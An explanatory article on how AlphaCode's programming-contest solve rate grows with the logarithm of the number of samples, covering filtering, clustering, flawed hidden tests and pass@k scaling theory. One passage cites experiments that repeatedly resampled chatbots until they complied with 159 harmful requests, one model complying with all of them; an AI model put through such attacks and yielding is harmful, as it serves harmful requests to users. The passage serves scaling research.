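# How AlphaCode's Solve Rate on Programming Contests Grows with the Logarithm of the Number of Samples

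## What did AlphaCode do, and what did it find about the number of samples?

AlphaCode is a program-writing system that DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, announced in February 2022. It reads a problem from a programming contest, writes up to a million candidate programs, and submits at most ten of them for judging. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) reported that the system did about as well as the median contestant. They also reported that the share of problems solved grew with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so that each tenfold increase in candidates raised the share by a roughly similar number of percentage points. Later systems have overtaken AlphaCode's score, but the curve remains of interest as an early measurement of what a finished model gains from inference-time compute, the computation spent using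 a model rather than training it.

### Programming contests

Entrants in a typical contest have about three hours to solve five to ten problems. Each problem is a few paragraphs long and includes a story that usually has no bearing on the solution, a description of the input and the required output, limits on running time and memory, and one or more example tests (sample inputs with their correct outputs). In a problem called Backspace, which Li and colleagues reprint, the program receives two strings of letters and must determine whether someone typing the first string could end up with the second by pressing the backspace key in place of some of the letters. Typing "ababa" this way can produce "ba" but not "bb". The program has two seconds to answer for as many as 100,000 such pairs, so a correct but slow method fails.

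The contestant submits a complete program, and a server runs it on a longer and more demanding set of hidden tests. The contestant then learns whether the program passed them all, but not necessarily why it failed. Contestants can guess, but they are penalized for wrong submissions and for the time they take.

Codeforces, the site DeepMind used, has more than 500,000 active users and holds weekly contests. It gives each contestant a rating. In *Open Codeforces Rating System*, the site's founder, Mike Mirzayanov (2015), describes the rating system as an extension of Elo from chess to games with many players. The gap between two contestants' ratings determines the probability that one finishes ahead of the other, and a 200-point lead corresponds to a roughly 75% chance. Problems also have ratings, from 800 for the easiest to 3500 for the hardest. Backspace, rated 1500, is of medium difficulty.

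### Sampling, and the work of 2021

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word fragment or symbol) of a text. To write a program, a computer picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it picks a token that marks the end. Each program produced this way is called a sample. Another run makes different random picks and yields a different program. A setting called temperature controls how often the picks differ from the most likely token, so samples vary more at higher temperatures.

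If a model has even a small chance of solving a problem, drawing more samples makes it more likely that one of them is right. Three groups had used this approach in 2021, on easier material and a much smaller scale, and Li and colleagues credit all three. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested OpenAI's Codex model on 164 short Python exercises. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per exercise and 70.2% with 100. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) drew 80 samples per exercise from a model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). At least one sample was right on about 60% of the exercises, but on many of those only one or two of the 80 worked. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) generated many answers to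 school arithmetic problems and trained a second model, a verifier, to pick the best.

The Codex work also popularised the measure that AlphaCode's authors adopted. The solve rate is the percentage of problems for which at least one submitted program passes all the judging tests, and pass@k is the solve rate when a model draws k samples per problem and may submit every one of them. Measuring it by drawing exactly k samples gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n, counted the c correct ones, and computed for each problem

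1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct program. With 200 samples of which two are correct, for instance, a random group of 100 has about a 75% chance of including at least one of the two. Averaging over the problems gives pass@k.

pass@k is too generous a measure for a contest, because nobody may submit a million programs. Li and colleagues therefore relied mainly on 10@k, the solve rate when the model draws k samples but may submit only ten. The system has to choose those ten using only information a contestant could have, mainly the example tests. AlphaCode discards every sample that fails those tests (filtering), and its full version then groups the remaining samples by their behaviour (clustering) to avoid submitting the same idea twice. If the system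 chose perfectly, 10@k would equal pass@k.

### How DeepMind built the system

DeepMind trained five models, labelled 300M, 1B, 3B, 9B and 41B for their approximate parameter counts. It first trained them on 715 gigabytes of public code in twelve programming languages from GitHub, a code-hosting site. It then fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on CodeContests, a collection of 13,328 contest problems with human solutions. The collection includes wrong solutions, labelled as wrong, and the prompt always asked for a correct one when the models generated programs. Part of the fine-tuning also pushed the models to concentrate on the kinds of solution to which they already assigned high probability. DeepMind's reasoning was that a contest problem needs only one working program, so the models did not have to reproduce the full range of what people write.

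People post contest solutions online, so a model's training data can easily include answers to the problems used to test it. Li and colleagues guarded against this by splitting the data by date. All the training data was public by 14 July 2021, the 117 validation problems (for tuning the system) appeared between then and 20 September, and the 165 test problems appeared after that. As a check, they took one solution from each training problem and tried all of these solutions on the validation problems. This solved 4.1% of the problems when the training and validation sets were split randomly, but none when they were split by date.

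A million samples are of little use if they are nearly identical, so AlphaCode varies them. It writes half of its programs in Python and half in C++, and uses a fairly high temperature. It also adds random hints to each prompt: a difficulty rating, and tags such as "greedy" or "number theory" that name a type of algorithm. The hints affect the output. On one problem with a neat number-theory solution, the model found 29 correct programs in 2,048 samples under the tag "number theory" and nine under "brute force". On the validation set, though, varying the tags helped about as much as using the correct ones. With 1,024 samples, the 1B model's 10@k was 13.5% with new random tags for every sample, 13.3% with the true tags, which contestants would not have, and 11.9% with one random set of tags per problem.

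Sampling speed also mattered. Changes to the network's design let the 1B model generate 4.74 samples per second on one of Google's TPU chips, compared with 0.37 for a more standard design with nearly the same solve rate. Even at the faster speed, generating a million samples for one problem takes about 59 chip-hours.

### The curve

The table gives 10@k with filtering but without clustering. Li and colleagues did not report a million-sample figure for the test set.

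| Model and problem set | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41B, validation | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 9B, validation | 16.9% | 22.6% | 27.1% | 30.1% |
| 1B, validation | 12.4% | 17.3% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| 41B, test | 15.6% | 23.2% | 27.7% | |
| 9B, test | 14.3% | 21.5% | 25.8% | |

Clustering lifts the 41B model's last validation figure to 34.2%, the number that most accounts of AlphaCode quote.

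Li and colleagues call the relation approximately log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in samples adds roughly the same number of points to the solve rate. The 41B model's successive gains on the validation set shrink from 7.0 points to 4.3 and then 3.6. If the first gain had persisted, the model would have reached about 38% at a million samples. A straight line rising 4.9 points per tenfold step still passes within about 1.2 points of each of the four solve rates, so log-linear is a fair description over this range. But the curve bends downward, as Li and colleagues note for 10@k at large budgets. The pass@k curve is straighter, which suggests that some of the bend comes from the difficulty of choosing ten programs out of so many.

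Even if the curve stopped flattening, drawing more samples would be an inefficient way to solve more problems. If every further tenfold increase added 3.6 points, as the last one did, which isn't guaranteed, the 41B model would need around a hundred billion samples per problem to solve half the validation set. Using a better model is more efficient. Li and colleagues found that larger models solve more problems with the same number of samples and also gain more from extra samples. Between a thousand and a million samples, the 1B model gains 11.8 points, the 9B model 13.2 and the 41B model 14.9. With ten thousand samples, the 41B model does almost as well as the 1B model with a million.

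A larger model uses more computation for each sample. Small models solved more problems when little computation was spent on sampling, and larger ones overtook them as that amount grew. The solve rate also rose approximately linearly with the logarithm of training compute, provided the model size suited the amount of compute. That finding rests on fewer data points, one for each model size. DeepMind also trained its bigger models on more data, up to 1,250 billion tokens for the 9B model, so size was not the only difference between them. The exception was the 41B model, whose training DeepMind stopped early, at 967 billion tokens, because it ran short of computing resources. The 41B model's narrow lead over the 9B model therefore probably understates what a model of that size could have done.

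### How firm the figures are

The authors did not draw a new set of samples for every point on a curve. They drew one large pool per problem, counted how many programs in it passed the example tests and how many were fully correct, and then simulated smaller draws from that pool. In each simulated draw of k samples, ten of the programs that pass the example tests go forward, and the problem counts as solved if any of the ten is correct. The average over many such draws is the 10@k figure. (For the clustered results, where each draw takes much more computation, they used five draws.)

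Averaging over the simulated draws removes most of the random variation when k is small compared with the pool. As k approaches the size of the pool, the draws contain nearly the same programs, so they vary less and averaging has less effect. The points on a curve are also all computed from the same pool, so the curve is smooth partly because of the method.

The small number of problems is a bigger limitation. If the 117 validation problems are treated as a random selection of similar problems, a solve rate near 30% has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 117), or about 4 percentage points. The true rate behind the measured 31.8% could then be anywhere from about 23% to 40%. Li and colleagues' confidence intervals for the 1B model are far narrower, 23.1% to 24.4% at a million samples, but they hold the problems fixed and cover only variation between training runs and between samples.

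Comparisons between points on one curve are more reliable than this error suggests, because every point uses the same problems and an unusually easy set would raise them all. The bend also appears on the test set, which has different and later problems. There, the 41B model gains 7.6 points and then 4.5, and the 9B model gains 7.2 and then 4.3. So the bend is probably real. The evidence that the 41B model has a steeper slope than the 9B model is weaker, because its lead at a million samples amounts to two validation problems, each worth 0.85 of a point. The evidence that larger models have steeper slopes comes mostly from the gap between the 1B model and the two largest.

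### The Codeforces trial

To compare AlphaCode with people, DeepMind tested it on all ten Codeforces contests of December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. DeepMind sampled programs from the 9B and 41B models together, then filtered and clustered them. It simulated taking part in each contest and submitted the programs after the contest had ended. Codeforces' judging is stricter than the CodeContests tests, which many slow programs pass.

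With at most ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode's average placing was in the top 54.3%, so a little over half of the participants did better. Its estimated rating was 1238, within the top 28% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. The authors suggest that the two percentages differ because stronger contestants enter more often. The paper lists 15 problems solved in the first run through the ten contests, 11 of them rated 1000 or lower and the hardest rated 1700. The average placing is less precise than the decimal implies, because it comes from only three runs, at 60.3%, 50.8% and 51.9%, which all reused the same samples in a different order. For problems with several valid answers, the authors also replaced the example outputs with more typical ones, which gave AlphaCode a slight advantage on about five of the solved problems.

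Without the ten-submission cap, AlphaCode's placing improved to the top 48.8%. It made an average of 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved, compared with 2.4 under the cap. The uncapped placing comes from only the second and third runs, which averaged about 51% with the cap, so removing the cap improved the placing by two or three points. The difference from the overall capped placing is more than five points, but that placing also includes the first run.

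The main results did not change when the paper appeared in *Science* that December. According to the journal's news report, reproduced on the research bibliography site Digital Scholarship, AlphaCode solved about 34% of problems and beat 45.7% of contestants, which puts it in the top 54.3%. DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022), a post updated for the publication, also gives its rank as the top 54%. Some of the press went further and called the system as good as an average programmer. Davis (2022), in *A short comment on AlphaCode*, pointed out that DeepMind had never claimed this, and people who enter programming contests are a select group.

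AlphaCode used a lot of computing power. The authors assumed that each contest lasted two hours, with 3,750 TPUv4 chips and 3,750 TPUv4i chips generating programs throughout. That is 15,000 chip-hours for one or two solved problems. Across the whole project, training and sampling each took hundreds of petaFLOPS-days, where one petaFLOPS-day is a million billion operations per second sustained for a day.

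Davis expected the number of samples needed to grow exponentially with program length. If a 20-line program takes a million samples, a 200-line program might then take 10^60. He thought this was a reasonable expectation but said it would have to be tested. It assumes that each additional line reduces the chance of success by the same factor, which may be about right for a fixed model that gets no feedback on its code. Later models routinely write 200-line programs in far fewer attempts because each attempt is much more likely to be correct.

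## How are ten submissions chosen from a million samples, and what is lost?

AlphaCode filters and clusters its samples to pick ten programs for each problem, and these solve about a third of the validation problems. On many of the others, the samples include a correct program that AlphaCode never submits.

### Filtering

Li and colleagues found that when the 41B model generates a million samples per problem, an average of 0.73% of them, or about 7,300, survive filtering on the example tests. The number varies widely between problems. No programs survive on nine of the 117 validation problems (about 8%), and only a little over a third of the problems have a survival rate clearly above zero. On some problems, tens of thousands of programs survive.

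Passing the examples is much easier than solving the problem. The example for Backspace, the typing problem described earlier, has only four yes-or-no cases, so random guessing would pass it one time in sixteen. This is why the 41B model can produce a passing program on 92% of the validation problems yet solve only a third of them.

Suppose that 7,300 of a million samples pass the filter, and that AlphaCode picks ten of them at random. If 10 of the 7,300 are correct, the chance that at least one pick is correct is about 1.4%. If 500 are correct, the chance is about 51%. Without the filter, ten random picks from the full million would have chances of about 0.01% and 0.5% in these two cases. Filtering therefore improves the chance of success by a factor of 100 or more, but that chance can still be low.

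Drawing more samples does not change these odds. Ten million samples would leave about 73,000 survivors, with the same proportion correct. With filtering alone, extra samples help on a given problem only until ten programs survive. A problem with a survival rate of 0.73% has ten survivors after about 1,400 samples. So nearly all of the gain between 100,000 and a million samples must come from problems where fewer than about one program in ten thousand passes the examples. This helps explain why the 10@k curve bends more than the pass@k curve.

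### Clustering

Random picks also waste submissions on programs that look different but behave identically. To avoid this, DeepMind trained a second model to write test inputs from a problem description. AlphaCode runs the surviving programs on 50 of these inputs and clusters those that give the same outputs. It considers up to 8,192 programs per problem, and DeepMind found no benefit from using more programs or inputs. It then submits one program from the largest cluster, one from the next largest, and so on. If there are fewer than ten clusters, it goes back to the largest and submits a different program from it.

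Clustering only compares programs with each other, so it does not require the correct outputs for the new inputs. Some of these inputs violate the problem's constraints. They can still separate programs that behave differently, but they can also put correct programs in different clusters, because correct programs may handle invalid inputs differently.

Li and colleagues tried several orders and found that largest first worked best. They suggest this is because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct ones tend to behave the same. *UCoder* (2025), a later method for generating code without supervision, relies on the same idea. In the example above, suppose the 500 correct programs all behave alike and no kind of wrong behaviour accounts for more than 400 programs. The correct cluster is then the largest, and the first submission solves the problem. If only ten programs are correct,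 their cluster probably ranks behind many larger ones. Clustering is most useful when correct programs are a sizeable minority of the survivors.

Clustering works less well when many programs share a mistake, such as the same misreading of the problem, or when correct programs disagree. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) calls exact matching of outputs brittle, because valid programs that differ on a single edge case no longer count as agreeing. *CoSPlay* (2026), which also selects programs by cluster, reduces one source of false disagreement by treating a crash as missing evidence. Problems that accept several different answers also cause trouble, and the AlphaCode paper estimates that they make up about a quarter of the validation set.

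### What each step adds

Li and colleagues compared four ways of choosing: random picks without filtering, random picks after filtering, filtering followed by clustering, and unlimited submissions, which gives pass@k. Without filtering, the solve rate stays flat as the number of samples grows, because ten random picks from a million samples are no better than the first ten samples. With filtering, the solve rate rises with the number of samples, and clustering raises it further, but it remains well below pass@k.

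The table shows how many percentage points clustering adds to the solve rate after filtering.

| Model and problem set | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, validation | −0.2 | +0.7 | +2.6 | +4.2 |
| 41B, validation | +4.1 | +2.3 | +3.6 | +2.4 |
| 41B, test | +0.8 | +2.2 | +1.9 | |

The 1B row is the most reliable because it averages over several trained models, while each 41B row comes from one. For the 1B model, clustering makes no difference at a thousand samples but helps more as the number of samples grows. The 41B results show no clear trend.

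On the validation set, the 41B model solves 31.8% of problems with 100,000 samples and clustering, the same as with a million samples and no clustering. Adding clustering at 100,000 samples therefore helps as much as drawing ten times as many samples. The 1B model shows nearly the same result, solving 24.1% with clustering and 24.2% with the tenfold increase. Clustering does not always help this much. On the test set, the 41B model solves 25.4% with 10,000 samples and clustering, but 27.7% with 100,000 samples and no clustering.

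In the Codeforces trial, the first correct program was sometimes hundreds of places down the ranking. On one problem rated 800, the easiest rating, a correct program came after 345 wrong submissions in one of the two uncapped runs and after seven in the other. The two runs shared a pool of samples but used different inputs for clustering. Another easy problem, rated 900, was solved after 359 wrong submissions.

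### The dependence on example tests

Davis objected that AlphaCode's success is "completely dependent" on the examples supplied with each problem. Without them, he wrote, the success rate would drop by a factor of about 100. The flat curve for unfiltered picks supports his general point about dependence. His estimate of the drop fits the worked example above, but it is too high as an average over problems, because some problems are easy enough to solve without a filter.

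A rough estimate from the published figures for the 1B model is that losing the filter would cut its solve rate by a factor of between four and forty. On average, 0.59% of the model's samples pass the examples, so at most 0.59% are correct. Ten random samples can then solve at most 5.9% of the validation problems, compared with 24.2% when the model filters a million. The lower limit on the solve rate without the filter comes from an easy validation problem called Mocha and Math, on which 12% of the model's samples are correct. Ten random samples would solve it about 73% of the time, which by itself contributes 0.6 percentage points to the solve rate.

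Davis accepts that contestants receive the examples too, but says that people could usually manage without them with a little more work. His objection does not make the comparison with contestants unfair. The one small exception is the replaced example outputs mentioned earlier, which DeepMind took from human solutions that no contestant could have seen.

The objection matters more for tasks outside contests, where there may be no quick check for filtering samples. The examples help mainly by filtering samples and less by explaining the task. When DeepMind removed them from the prompt, the 1B model's 10@k with 1,024 samples fell only from 13.8% to 10.4%, still well above the 5.9% that ten unfiltered samples could reach.

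### How good are the hidden tests?

A rising solve rate means more problems have a submission that passes the tests, but some of those submissions may be wrong. Codeforces does not show its longer tests in full, so the data DeepMind collected had only about 12 tests per problem. DeepMind created more by altering existing inputs, such as by changing numbers slightly or swapping characters. It kept a new input only if 30 correct human solutions all gave the same output. It also dropped validation and test problems that still had too few tests. The validation problems then averaged about 204 tests each.

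"Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode" reports a manual check of 50 problems that the 1B model had apparently solved, with one accepted program examined for each. With the original tests, 62% of the accepted programs were false positives, meaning that they were wrong but passed. With the extended tests, only 4% were false positives, but 46% were either wrong or too slow for the problem's time limit, and a real contest would have rejected them. With only 50 programs, the 46% figure could easily be off by ten points, and some of the problems may have had a faster solution among their samples. Even so, the CodeContests solve rates are probably well above what the same programs would score on Codeforces.

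The results by difficulty also cast doubt on some of the measured solves. With 100,000 samples, the 41B model solved 31.6% of the eight hardest validation problems, rated 3200 or more, but only 17.3% of those rated 1200 to 1500. On the test set, it solved none of the twelve hardest. Li and colleagues attribute the high rates on hard problems to slow programs being counted as correct and to the small number of problems in each group. Problems rated 2000 or more contribute about 7.4 of the 28.2 points in the validation solve rate and 4.4 of the 27.7 on the test set. Those points are doubtful, since the hardest problem AlphaCode solved in any of its three Codeforces runs was rated 1800.

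This could affect the slope of the curve as well as its height. If extra samples mostly help solve harder problems, slow programs may make up a larger share of the later gains. The audit can't settle this because it covered only programs from pools of a million samples, and the Codeforces trial can't because it did not measure how the results changed with the number of samples.

The tests also reject some correct programs. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the dataset's supposedly correct solutions on the 122 test problems that had solutions in Python 3. On 35 of these problems, the tests rejected at least one solution. Some tests demand one particular output where the problem allows several. Others use altered inputs that break the problem's rules, such as a zero where the number must be positive. *CodeHacker* (2026) found that only about 71% of the CodeContests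 tests it checked satisfied the stated constraints.

These errors lower the solve rate, but they may also account for some of its rise. On a faulty problem, drawing more samples makes it more likely that one will match whatever output the tests require. *CodeContests+* (2025), a rebuilt version of the dataset, judges programs more accurately with a quarter as many tests. Simply adding tests is less effective. *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports that larger versions of the rebuilt set catch more wrong programs but also reject more correct ones.

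### The false-positive bound

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argue that an imperfect check limits what repeated sampling can achieve. Suppose that a sample is correct with probability p, and that the check accepts every correct program and a fraction f of the wrong ones. Out of all samples, a share p is correct and accepted, and a share f(1 − p) is wrong and accepted. An accepted program is therefore correct with probability

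p / (p + f(1 − p)).

The formula does not include the number of samples. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that some program passes the check, but it does not raise the probability that a passing program is correct.

The paper estimates these quantities for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on the Python exercises that OpenAI had used to test Codex. On the harder exercises, p was 0.13 and f was 0.25, so only 37% of accepted programs were correct. On the easier ones, where p was 0.87, 96% were correct. The paper also finds that weaker models produce false positives more often. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited samples could not match a single sample from a strong one.

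In AlphaCode, the example tests are the imperfect check. If 500 of a million samples are correct and 7,300 pass, p is 0.0005 and f is about 0.0068, so a randomly chosen survivor has a 6.8% chance of being correct. This would be the ceiling if AlphaCode could submit only one, but ten judged attempts raise it to the 51% calculated earlier. A wrong submission also brings only a penalty in the contest, whereas a false positive in ordinary software could put a bug into use. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of a false positive at four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted.

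Clustering can beat the 51% because it uses the agreement between programs as well as whether each one passes. The bound also applies to the hidden tests when they are imperfect. pass@k counts a problem as solved if any sample passes the hidden tests, and rare false positives have many chances to appear among a million samples. Part of the gap between AlphaCode's selection and pass@k may therefore come from problems that no sample really solves.

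### The limit on choosing the largest cluster

Selecting programs by agreement is also limited. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyses the simplest version of the method, which returns the most common answer in the pool. As the pool grows, that answer settles on the one the model is most likely to give. More samples therefore make the method more reliable if the model's most likely answer is right, but more likely to fail if it is wrong, even though a larger pool is more likely to contain the right answer.

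Voting, which picks the most common answer, was tested on 500 competition mathematics problems with 256 attempts per problem from a small Llama model. The right answer appeared among the attempts on 88% of the problems, but voting picked it on only 45%, and its success rate had levelled off by about 64 attempts. More than half of the attempts were correct on only 20% of the problems, so voting often succeeded with a minority of correct attempts because the wrong answers were scattered. This supports the AlphaCode paper's explanation of why large clusters tend to be correct, although mathematical answers are much simpler to compare than the behaviour of programs.

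*CoSPlay* argues that the largest cluster converges on the correct behaviour as the pool grows. Bay and Yearick's reasoning implies that this holds only when the correct behaviour is already the model's most common one. AlphaCode submits from up to ten clusters, so the correct behaviour only has to be among the ten most common. If it is the fortieth most common, more samples will only make it rank fortieth more consistently.

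AlphaCode had not clearly reached this ceiling at a million samples. The last tenfold increase in samples added 4.3 points to the 1B model's clustered solve rate and 2.4 points to the 41B model's. But on problems where more than 8,192 programs pass the examples, AlphaCode already leaves some of those programs out of the clustering, and more samples would not improve its choice of submissions.

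## Why does the solve rate follow the logarithm of the number of samples?

Imperfect selection explains why AlphaCode's curve lies below pass@k. But pass@k, which assumes perfect selection, also rises by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in samples, because the problems differ enormously in difficulty. The chance of solving any single problem does not follow this pattern.

### One problem

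Let p be the single-sample success rate, the probability that one random sample solves a given problem. If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

AlphaCode varies the programming language and the hints from sample to sample, and p is then an average over those settings.

If p, the probability that a single sample solves a problem, were 0.0001 for every problem, pass@k would be 1% at 100 samples, 9.5% at 1,000, 63% at 10,000 and nearly 100% at 100,000. On a logarithmic axis, this curve is nearly flat at first, rises steeply, then flattens again. AlphaCode's solve rate instead rises slowly as the number of samples grows a thousandfold, so p must vary a great deal between problems.

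The filtering results support the same conclusion, because the share of samples that pass the example tests is an upper limit on p. That share is clearly above zero for just over a third of the validation problems, yet the 41B model found a program that passes these tests for 92% of all the validation problems. So on more than half of the problems, the share is too small to see on DeepMind's plot but large enough to produce a passing program in a million samples.

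### A spread of problems

Suppose that log p is spread evenly over D powers of ten. Then 1/D of the problems have p between 0.1 and 1, another 1/D have p between 0.01 and 0.1, and so on down to 10^−D. With k samples, the model solves almost every problem whose p is far above 1/k and almost none whose p is far below it. Multiplying k by ten lets the model solve the problems in one more of these ranges, which adds 1/D to the solve rate.

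The exact calculation averages 1 − (1 − p)^k over all the problems. As long as k is well below 10^D, the result is

pass@k ≈ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) / (D ln 10).

The thousandth sample therefore adds a thousandth as much as the first. The sum in brackets is close to ln k + 0.577, which gives

pass@k ≈ (log10 k + 0.25) / D.

With D = 20, the solve rate is 16% at 1,000 samples, 21% at 10,000, 26% at 100,000 and 31% at a million. These numbers are an illustration, not a fit to AlphaCode's results, though they look similar. AlphaCode's published figures are 10@k, which also depends on how the 10 submissions are chosen from the k samples. The illustration also has too many easy problems. It implies that 2.2% of all samples are correct, while only 0.73% of the 41B model's samples pass even the example tests.

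The slope of the curve at k samples roughly measures the share of problems for which p, the chance that a single sample is correct, is near 1/k, averaged over a factor of ten to a hundred in p. If that share changes slowly, the curve will look straight over a range as short as AlphaCode's, even if the problems aren't spread exactly evenly across the logarithm of p. A log-linear curve is therefore weak evidence about how a model works. It mostly shows that the problems vary widely in difficulty for that model.

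### How far the line can be extended

The same reasoning limits extrapolation. Suppose that 5% of the problems fall in each of the first seven bands, down to p = 10^−7. These account for nearly all of the solve rate up to a million samples, provided that p is much smaller for the other 65%. Here are three possibilities for that 65%, all of which give 16%, 21%, 26% and 31% at the four sample sizes above:

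- The even spread continues to 10^−20. A billion samples per problem then solve 46%.
- The model can never solve any of them. The solve rate stops at 35%.
- They all have p between 10^−9 and 10^−8. A billion samples solve 94%.

The measured curve ends at a million samples, which is too few to tell these possibilities apart. The earlier estimate that AlphaCode would need around a hundred billion samples to solve half the validation set depends on something like the first being true.

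### Large Language Monkeys

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues measured pass@k, which they call coverage, on a wider range of tasks. They drew 10,000 independent samples per problem for school arithmetic, competition mathematics, formal proofs and CodeContests, and 250 per problem for real software issues from GitHub, where each attempt takes more compute.

Coverage rose in almost every case. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. The even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on competition mathematics. The exception was CodeContests for the Pythia family, whose models solved no problems even with 10,000 samples. Repeated sampling helps only if p is high enough that a correct sample is likely to appear within the budget.

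Gemma-2B's curve can't have been straight over the whole range. Taking ten times as many samples can multiply pass@k by at most ten, so pass@k was at most 0.2% at 10 samples and 2% at 100. At least 5.1 of the 7.1 points must have come after the first 100 samples. Brown and colleagues describe the curves as S-shaped on a logarithmic axis. Such a curve, which is nearly straight in the middle, would result if the problems varied in difficulty but few were very easy or very hard.

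To describe the whole curve, they fitted

coverage ≈ exp(−a·k^(−b)),

where a and b are positive constants for a given model and task. In this formula the negative logarithm of coverage falls as a power law, meaning by the same factor for each tenfold increase in k. The fit is good for most of the models and tasks but visibly poor for some, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs.

This formula and the log-linear one can be hard to tell apart. The table compares the D = 20 illustration with a log-linear curve whose constants (a = 2.84, b = 0.0646) are chosen to match it at 1,000 and a million samples.

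| Samples | Log-linear, D = 20 | exp(−a·k^(−b)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 21% |
| 100,000 | 26% | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 31% | 31% |
| 10^9 | 46% | 47% |
| 10^12 | 61% | 62% |
| 10^18 | 91% | 82% |

Over AlphaCode's range they differ by less than half a percentage point, far less than the uncertainty from having only 117 problems. They differ clearly only with very few samples or with impossibly many.

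### Where the power law comes from

The fitted form poses a puzzle. On each problem, the chance that all samples fail shrinks exponentially with k, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show that the slower average comes from a small number of very hard problems. They prove that, for large k, −log(pass@k) falls as k^(−b) only if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), and that this condition is also sufficient. (The proof assumes some regularity near zero and that no problem is strictly impossible.)

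Under this condition, each power-of-ten band contains fewer problems than the one before it, by a factor of 10^b. If b is 0.3, each band has half as many problems as the last. If b is 0.0646, as in the table, each has 14% fewer, so the problems are spread almost evenly across the bands. As b approaches zero, the spread becomes even and the growth becomes log-linear.

A perfectly even spread that stops at some smallest p doesn't satisfy the condition. Schaeffer and colleagues also analyze this case and find that the failure rate falls exponentially once k is large enough to solve the hardest problem. With D = 20, that takes about 10^20 samples. The theorem describes the far end of the curve, where the model has solved nearly every problem, so it doesn't determine the shape of AlphaCode's curve below a million samples.

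To test the idea, they used the Monkeys data for seven Pythia models on 128 competition mathematics problems. They estimated b from the coverage curve and from the distribution of single-sample success rates, and the two estimates agreed closely. Both come from the same samples, so this is more a consistency check than an independent prediction. Stronger evidence comes from an exception in a separate set of experiments, where researchers had repeatedly tried to make chatbots comply with 159 harmful requests. The success rate followed a power law for most models but rose faster for Llama 3 8B. That model had complied with every request within the sampling budget, so it had no tail of very hard cases, which the theory requires for a power law.

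*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) reached a similar result earlier. It assumes that failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and caps the solve rate to account for problems that the language model never solves. The unsolved share of the solvable problems then falls as a power of k, the number of samples, with an exponent of about 0.35 for the curves in *Large Language Monkeys*.

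Levi also shows that a model fits about as well at large k if it assumes that all problems are equally hard but attempts are correlated, so that each new attempt helps less than the one before. The shape of the curve alone therefore can't prove that difficulty varies. Brown and colleagues provide better evidence. They counted the correct samples for each problem and found widely different shares, and they drew every sample independently, so the correlation would have no obvious source.

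### Do better models have steeper curves?

DeepMind found that its larger models gained more from each tenfold increase in samples. In what sounds like a different result, Brown and colleagues found that the curves within a model family seem to have the same shape and slope but different horizontal positions. If so, a better model needs fewer samples by the same factor at every target solve rate. This would happen if the better model multiplied every small p by the same number.

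Both observations could be true at once, because over a fixed range of samples one model may be on the flat lower part of the S-shaped curve while a better one has reached the steep middle. But that can't explain AlphaCode, because its curves bend downward, and shifting such a curve to the left makes it shallower over the same range.

In the published 10@k figures, the 1B model solves 17.3% of the validation problems with 10,000 samples, about the same as the 41B model's 16.9% with 1,000. If the curves differed only by a sideways shift, the two solve rates should stay about equal as both sample counts grow by the same factor. With 100 times as many samples, the 1B model solves 24.2% (at 1,000,000 samples) and the 41B model 28.2% (at 100,000). This gap still favours DeepMind's reading, though it amounts to only about five problems, and selection may account for some of it, since 10@k levels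 off on a problem once ten programs pass the examples.

The Pythia fits by Schaeffer and colleagues also show that larger models need far fewer samples and have steeper curves. In the fitted formula, b rises from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest, whereas a purely sideways shift would change only a. Between the same two models, the number of samples at which the fitted curve reaches 37% falls from about 46,000 to about 46.

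Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues found the same steepening in models they trained at Apple (*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, 2025). On the Python exercises from the Codex work, b increased with training compute. They fitted a formula with a term for this effect to results from the smaller training runs, with at most 32 samples per problem. The formula predicted the remaining pass rates with an average error of 2.8 percentage points.

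At its steepest, the fitted form rises by about 85 × b points per tenfold increase in samples. That is 16 to 31 points for the Pythia models on mathematics, compared with around five for AlphaCode. One likely reason is that a weak model can sometimes guess a short numerical answer but is very unlikely to guess a whole program, so p can fall much lower on contest problems.

### Forecasting pass@k from few samples

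If the spread of p determines the curve, it should be possible to estimate the spread from a small experiment and calculate the rest of the curve. The usual shortcut is to extend a straight line through the measured points on logarithmic axes. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why this goes wrong. The points all come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The measured sample counts may also be too small for the power law to hold.

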